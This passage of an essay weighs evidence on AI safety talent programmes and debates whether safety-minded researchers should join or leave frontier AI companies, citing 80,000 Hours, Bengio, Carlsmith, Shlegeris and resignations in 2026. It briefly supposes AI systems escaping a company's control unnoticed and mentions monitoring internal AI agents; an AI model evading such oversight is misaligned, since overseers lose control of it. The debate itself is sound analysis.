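These trials had the best design of any evaluation here, but their results were inconclusive. People dropped out of the invited and control groups at different rates, which can undo the benefit of randomising. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size, none of them statistically significant. The organisers also looked up applicants' jobs on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they had applied, which avoided the problem of unreturned surveys. They found the results promising, but the period was probably too short for many career changes. An hour's call is a much weaker intervention than a four-month fellowship, so the trials are more useful as a guide to running an evaluation than as evidence of what a fellowship achieves.

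Fodor and Tidmarsh compared people who attended a 2023 effective altruism conference in Australia with people who didn't, surveying both groups around the time of the event and about six months later. Only 78 people completed both surveys. Across 20 measures of attitudes and behaviour, the only significant difference was in donations, which the researchers attributed to the timing of annual gifts. For most measures, they could rule out effects larger than about 20 per cent.

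Attendees already had more friends in the movement than the comparison group before the conference, 12.9 on average against 4.9. The follow-up reached only about 15 per cent of attendees, so if the conference transformed a few careers, the survey could easily have missed them. The results are still evidence against the idea that such events noticeably change most attendees. The survey took 100 hours of work and cost about A$4,000, less than the AI Leadership Collective budgeted for a single fellow.

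Leaf, which helps able British teenagers explore how to do good, changed its plans because of an evaluation. In 2023 it received 755 applications for a residential fellowship and compared how those it accepted and those it narrowly rejected were doing three months later, adjusting for differences between the two groups. It found some positive changes, but fewer than it had hoped for given the expense. Its director guessed that the fellowship was about a third as cost-effective as the previous year's, and shifted priority from residential programmes to cheaper online ones. Leaf's public account doesn't give effect sizes, and three months is too short to show where a teenager's career will lead.

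AI safety organisations have more placements to report but weaker evidence of having caused them. Kairos, which supports university groups and runs a large research training programme called SPAR, identified around 80 past participants in full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations. An AI agent searched for them, and staff checked each one by hand against a fairly demanding definition. Kairos believes it was the main cause of a large fraction of these careers, partly because many of the people had taken part in no other AI safety programme. That is a reasonable clue, but someone Kairos reached first might have joined a different programme a few months later if Kairos had not existed.

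Funders see high returns from talent programmes. After two years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Hazell (2025) writes in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* of being surprised by how well such programmes do for their cost. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, estimates that each dollar from a recent round of grants for career programmes, many of them outside AI, will produce about $5,500 of social benefit, though it calls the numbers early and uncertain. Any such estimate depends on how many people would have changed careers anyway, which a funder has to guess when its grantees have never measured it. Coefficient Giving also found that applicants varied widely in how they monitored outcomes, and is considering a project on clearer standards.

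Organisers who expect dangerous AI within a few years may still have time for a long study. Kairos now believes that its most promising participants start having an impact in about five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it once expected. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round and expects to accept well over 500 people. If it offered places at random to half of 164 borderline applicants, a single round would be enough to detect a rise from 20 to 40 per cent in the share with safety jobs a year later. It would still have to trace their cases one by one to learn whether any of them changed a company's practice.

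## Objections: faster AI, cover for the companies and better uses of talent

If a trial showed that a fellowship put people into frontier AI companies who would otherwise have worked elsewhere, some critics would count that against the fellowship. They think insiders speed up AI, make the companies look safer than they are, and could do more useful work outside.

### Faster AI

The acceleration objection has three premises:

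1. Much of what insiders do, including some safety research, makes models more useful.
2. More useful models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more capable models.
3. The sooner dangerous AI arrives, the less time people have to prepare for it.

If all three hold, an insider can raise catastrophic risk while doing exactly the work they were placed there to do. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. Many researchers regard it as an alignment technique, but it also helped make chatbots good enough to sell. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, adds that research on a dangerous ability can give colleagues the idea of building it.

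In the August 2024 version of its career review, 80,000 Hours thinks that the great majority of roles at these companies, including those in sales, marketing and human resources, speed up AI, and that this may be their main effect. It advises people to avoid such roles unless they have great trust in the company's leaders. It makes an exception for jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk, such as alignment research, information security, some governance work and writing the rules for safe release. Some of these jobs also speed up AI, but 80,000 Hours guesses that they often reduce risk by more than the speed-up increases it.

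Whether that guess is right depends on quantities that nobody can measure well. Suppose, with invented figures, that each month of lost preparation raises the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and that a researcher's new method lowers it by 0.01 points. If the method also brings dangerous AI forward by a day, the lost day adds about 0.003 points of risk, and the method is still worth having. If it improves the product enough to bring dangerous AI forward by a week, the lost week adds about 0.023 points, and the method does more harm than good. People who agree on all three premises can therefore still disagree about a particular project.

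Part of the review is out of date. In 2024, 80,000 Hours thought that training ever larger models did most to speed up AI, and that later stages such as fine-tuning did less. Companies have since made much of their progress through reinforcement learning after pretraining, so joining a team that does this training is no longer relatively harmless.

Managers can also tell safety researchers to do work they never signed up for, as Ellen points out. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for jobs aimed at catastrophic risk try out for other roles instead.

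Some people reply that going faster can be safer. If companies slow their research while the world's supply of computing power keeps growing, a later advance could use all that hardware at once, leaving less time to adapt. Ellen answers that AI companies contribute to this growth, because they were buying chips faster than Nvidia could make them, which gave chipmakers a reason to expand. This weakens the argument, though a company could slow its research without buying fewer chips.

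Another reply is that the world is safer if the most responsible company stays ahead. Ellen notes that staff at competing companies can all say this about their own employer. Chughtai (2025), in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*, agrees that it can't be true of every company. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in November 2025, thinks the claim is probably true of Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he writes that he feels worse about the state of AI when he imagines it without the company, but adds that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

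### Whether someone else would do the job anyway

People who consider a job that speeds up AI sometimes argue that someone else would do it if they didn't. On this view, what matters is the difference between them and the runner-up for the job:

net effect on safety = (their safety contribution − the runner-up's) − (their acceleration − the runner-up's)

A commenter on Ellen's post uses this reasoning to defend even jobs building more capable models. The commenter argues that a worried engineer would do about the same engineering as the runner-up but would care about safety, which the runner-up would not. Suppose the worried engineer's work adds 10 units of risk by speeding up AI, and the runner-up's would add 9. If the worried engineer also removes 2 units by arguing for precautions, and the runner-up would remove none, then hiring the worried engineer adds 8 units of risk instead of 9.

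This assumes that the company has only one job to fill. If it is short of good engineers and hires the runner-up as well, all 10 units of acceleration are additional, and the net effect is a loss of 8 units (2 − 10). 80,000 Hours rejects the replaceability argument partly for this reason, since high salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies can't get as much talent as they want. It adds that anyone who gets an offer is probably better at the job than the runner-up, which is bad if the job is harmful. It also sees a strong common-sense moral case against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would do it.

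The same argument about replaceability weakens the case for taking some safety jobs. Chughtai, who was about to join a company's safety team, reports that many more people want to work on such teams than the companies can hire. The runner-up may be almost as good and just as worried about catastrophe, which is a good reason to doubt that taking a popular safety job adds much. Replaceability is still a poor excuse for taking a job that makes models more capable, because the companies compete hard for people to do that work.

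### Cover for the companies

Ellen also objects that safety staff give companies cover. A visible safety team makes a company look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers. If a researcher helps the company's reputation more than safety, and the company uses that reputation to build dangerous AI faster, the researcher's work is harmful overall.

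Ellen thinks this is the normal case because he doubts safety researchers can ever catch up. He thinks no general method for containing models will keep pace, because other engineers keep making them more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. Critics who are less pessimistic about the science still argue that companies favour safety research that improves the next product over research on controlling AI much more capable than people.

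The best reply is that a company would keep most of its cover even if the worried staff left. It could fill the safety team with people who worry less and publish the same kind of material, perhaps a little less convincingly. The company would then lose some real safety work but very little of its reputation. Ellen replies that people should look beyond the individual's decision. If organisations such as 80,000 Hours stopped recommending these jobs and explained why, that would, unlike one engineer's refusal, make a whole community see that it might need to restrict the companies' work.

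Insiders can also refuse to reassure the public. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two of the company's research leaders publicly agreed with much of Coxon's warning, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing AI's reasoning, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

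These statements are hard to call safety-washing, though frankness can also improve a company's reputation. Ten weeks later, investors bought Anthropic's shares in the largest stock market listing on record. The warnings may have made the company seem honest, or investors may not have cared about them.

Carlsmith tried to limit the cover he would give Anthropic. Before he started work there, he published a long account of his disagreements with the company, including his view that it has a serious chance of causing or helping to cause human extinction. The company agreed that he could write freely about AI in his own name, though he needs its approval to write about his work there. Anyone who reads the account will know the limits of his endorsement, but many people will learn only that a prominent writer on AI risk took the job.

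### Who would notice recklessness

If everyone worried about catastrophe left, the people building the models would mostly discuss the danger with colleagues who shared their confidence. The commenter who defended capability jobs thinks beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so persuasive dissenters can shift what everyone believes. The commenter also expects colleagues to take a worried engineer more seriously than a worried safety researcher, because worrying is part of the researcher's job. Even a safety employee with no power to stop anything can write down objections that investigators may need later.

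Some critics doubt that insiders would sound the alarm when it mattered. Companies may share the most important information only with senior staff. An employee who exposes a problem will probably lose access to sensitive work, so they have to choose carefully when to speak up. There may never be an obvious time to do it, because evidence that seems conclusive to a specialist may not persuade a politician.

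In 2024 Ellen asked why nobody had blown the whistle. The same commenter answered that there was nothing to expose, since everyone knew the companies were trying to build AI as capable as people, and that employees would speak up once the danger was close. Ellen thought waiting until then left almost no margin for error. He wanted employees to disclose present harms, such as the illegal use of data, because lawsuits over those could restrict the companies before the larger danger arrived.

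Coxon's case answers some of these doubts. He had been at Anthropic for four months and told Axios he had not personally seen it compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. His post still drew more than 115 million views, so an insider can get attention without seniority or a secret document. But the timing may have mattered more than anything he did. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023.

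Employees are also no longer the only people who can notice recklessness at AI companies. METR's evaluators are inside Anthropic and free to publish, so it matters less whether any one worried person stays there. At companies that keep evaluators out or closely control what they see, employees are still the most likely source of a warning.

### Three arguments for leaving

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, asked safety-minded staff to leave the companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argues that the companies' safety efforts do too little to slow a dangerous race, because they sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that each company has to win because its rivals would be worse, and he doesn't expect governments to regulate in time. He writes that independent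 organisations lack time and people. These premises imply that a safety-minded researcher would do more good at one of those organisations.

Bengio acknowledges that people who stay have real reasons, above all their access to far more information and resources than the public has. He also admits that he once avoided thinking about the harm his research might do because he loved the work, and he asks them whether they are doing the same. In November he was a little blunter, telling CBS News that even safety staff at the companies were contributing to the danger "in some ways" (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

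Bengio has an interest in the answer, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, which would benefit if researchers took his advice. Canada and Germany awarded LawZero CAN$300 million in September, according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. His interest doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason for readers to judge the outside option for themselves. Wiblin reports that critics think LawZero's design might be less technically sound in practice than on paper, and might arrive too late because the leading companies move so fast and matching them costs so much. Bengio told CBS News that LawZero had since shifted its research towards goals it could reach sooner.

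Coxon's argument was more about the pace of AI development than the best use of talent. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reports that he had trained models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and specialised in pretraining. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself, and thought that only extraordinary confidence that no better path existed could justify trying to solve alignment in a hurry. He left the AI industry altogether. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have started to vest. His resignation removed a skilled person who was making models more capable, so it is weak evidence about whether a safety researcher should leave.

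Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, and that governments are unlikely to restrain them while outsiders can't see what is happening inside. Benton adds that a company could even lose control of its systems without the public finding out. A researcher inside Anthropic can make one company's models safer, but Benton hopes to give every frontier company more reason to address the risks by showing that independent checks are possible.

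Outside organisations also do research that the companies neglect. Chughtai notes that most promising approaches to AI safety began outside the companies, which adopted them later, and suggests that people with unusual ideas may have more freedom to pursue them outside. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* (2026) instead recommends working at the banks, hospitals and software firms that use AI. Its argument mostly concerns harms that are already happening, so it gives someone focused on extinction less reason to move.

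### Why others stay

Buck Shlegeris, who imagined the ten worried employees at a careless company, has talked to many people who left AI companies because they thought their employers were too reckless. He says most left mainly because they found the work very unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere, rather than to protest. He usually advises such people to stay if their company has very few safety staff, though his advice depends on their skills.

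He makes an exception for Anthropic because it already has so many safety-minded employees, though someone might still join it to do research that other companies could use.

Shlegeris and Bengio disagree partly because they want insiders to achieve different things. Bengio wants to slow the race, which safety staff have little power to do. Shlegeris wants a few insiders to make a careless company's AI less likely to escape control, which they might manage even if the race continues. Readers who expect easy precautions to fail against very capable AI should find Bengio more persuasive, while those who think nobody will stop the race have more reason to agree with Shlegeris.

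Carlsmith thinks people should work both on restraining AI development and on making AI safe, because most plans for a slowdown use the extra time for safety research. He joined Anthropic to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave, a job he thought suited him unusually well. He accepts that he is adding to a concentration of safety-minded people at one company, which could encourage groupthink and make them less willing to criticise it. He thinks some of Anthropic's safety staff would be right to work there even if the company turned out to be harmful overall.

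Hubinger still works at Anthropic, which he says is "trying its best". He thinks its current models pose little risk, but he worries about superintelligence that might emerge when AI systems improve themselves. If he is right, safety staff may have some time to prepare before the most dangerous models exist.

Other people stay for worse reasons. Bengio quotes Coxon's description of staff who are all but resigned to the race and concentrate on doing their own work as safely as they can. Benton describes safety researchers who fear that less conscientious people would take their place. That fear is reasonable on a team with few worried people, but much less so at Anthropic, where plenty of other worried people want the job.

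### Two people with job offers

A company's carelessness can be a reason to take one job there and refuse another. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful AI is useful no matter how irresponsible the company is, but that working on its communications is not.

| | Security engineer | Research engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Careless about catastrophic risk | Anthropic |
| Job | Protecting model weights and monitoring internal AI agents | Making Claude better at long tasks |
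| Safety-minded colleagues | Four | Hundreds |
| Best outside option | A security job at a bank | Leading a short-staffed project at an independent evaluator |

The security engineer already works at the careless company and is thinking of leaving. The job does little to make models more capable, and even reckless executives don't want a rival or a foreign government to steal their model. If the engineer left, four people would have to cover the work or persuade the company to hire someone who cares as much. The bank job would do nothing about catastrophic risk. The engineer should probably stay, as long as the strain is bearable and the company doesn't use the work to mislead regulators.

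The research engineer hopes to join Anthropic now and move to a safety team later. That move might never happen, and until it does, the job would mostly speed up AI. Anthropic has many other employees who worry about safety, while the evaluator may have to cancel its project if nobody leads it. The research engineer should probably turn Anthropic down.

Both answers would reverse if a few facts changed. If the careless company moved the security engineer to a team that makes models run faster, the engineer would lose the main reason to stay. Anthropic would be the better choice for the research engineer if it offered a safety job that depended on a method the engineer had invented, and if the evaluator had found another project leader.

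Either of them could later misjudge the job because of friends at work, a high salary or shares. 80,000 Hours advises people at these companies to keep friends and savings outside them, stay in touch with others working on the risks, and be ready to quit. It also helps to decide in advance what would count as a reason to leave. Carlsmith, for example, wrote before he started that he would consider being kept from the public writing he wanted to do a strong reason to leave.

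### Which objections apply to programmes

The objection that placements speed up AI development is more serious for a programme than for one person. 80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who said that about 6,000 authors took part in the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021, so one more researcher would add only a six-thousandth to work on capabilities. The adviser thought the benefits to safety of learning from such a job could easily be larger, but warned that this reasoning doesn't apply to major companies or funders. On the same figures, a programme that put 70 people into capabilities jobs would add more than 1 per cent. It would also help the companies fill jobs faster by giving them more applicants to choose from.

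A programme can reduce this harm by restricting the roles it supports. In the exchange under his 2024 post, Ellen complained that 80,000 Hours advertised jobs at AI companies such as prompt engineer and IT support. 80,000 Hours had removed one of the jobs he flagged but defended the rest, saying that even roles outside safety could be the best career step for some readers. It says its job board now lists only safety, policy and security roles at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A company has little reason to set such limits on its own programme, because they would keep talented people away from the work it most wants done. Anthropic's fellowship, for example, has added tracks in machine learning performance and reinforcement learning.

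Restricting job titles won't stop a company from transferring people afterwards. An organiser could ask former fellows each year what they work on, and stop counting them as safety placements if they have moved to capabilities work.

Programmes also give the companies more cover than individuals do. Another commenter asked 80,000 Hours whether its recommendations created a "halo effect", in which people who trust 80,000 Hours come to trust the companies too. An independent programme can avoid this by excluding companies that break their safety commitments and publishing its reasons. A company's own fellowship can't credibly threaten to exclude the company. But Shlegeris's advice implies that safety staff may be most useful at a company that breaks its commitments. An independent programme could stop advertising that company's jobs, perhaps with an exception for security roles, while still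 helping people who already work there.

Whether someone has something better to do depends mostly on the person, but organisers can influence their options. A fellowship that introduces people only to Anthropic's mentors will lead many of them to Anthropic. If it also introduced them to METR, government institutes and university groups, more of them could compare offers. A secondment goes further by giving everyone a job to return to.

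Programmes for existing employees are less open to the objection that they speed up AI, because their members already work at the companies. They could still do harm by keeping people in jobs they ought to leave. A coach who has spent three months helping an engineer set up a monitoring rota will want the engineer to stay and run it. The programme could offer each member a conversation with an adviser who has no stake in the project, and pay a few months' salary to those who resign over safety. At these companies' salaries, the payments would cost far more per person than the coaching.
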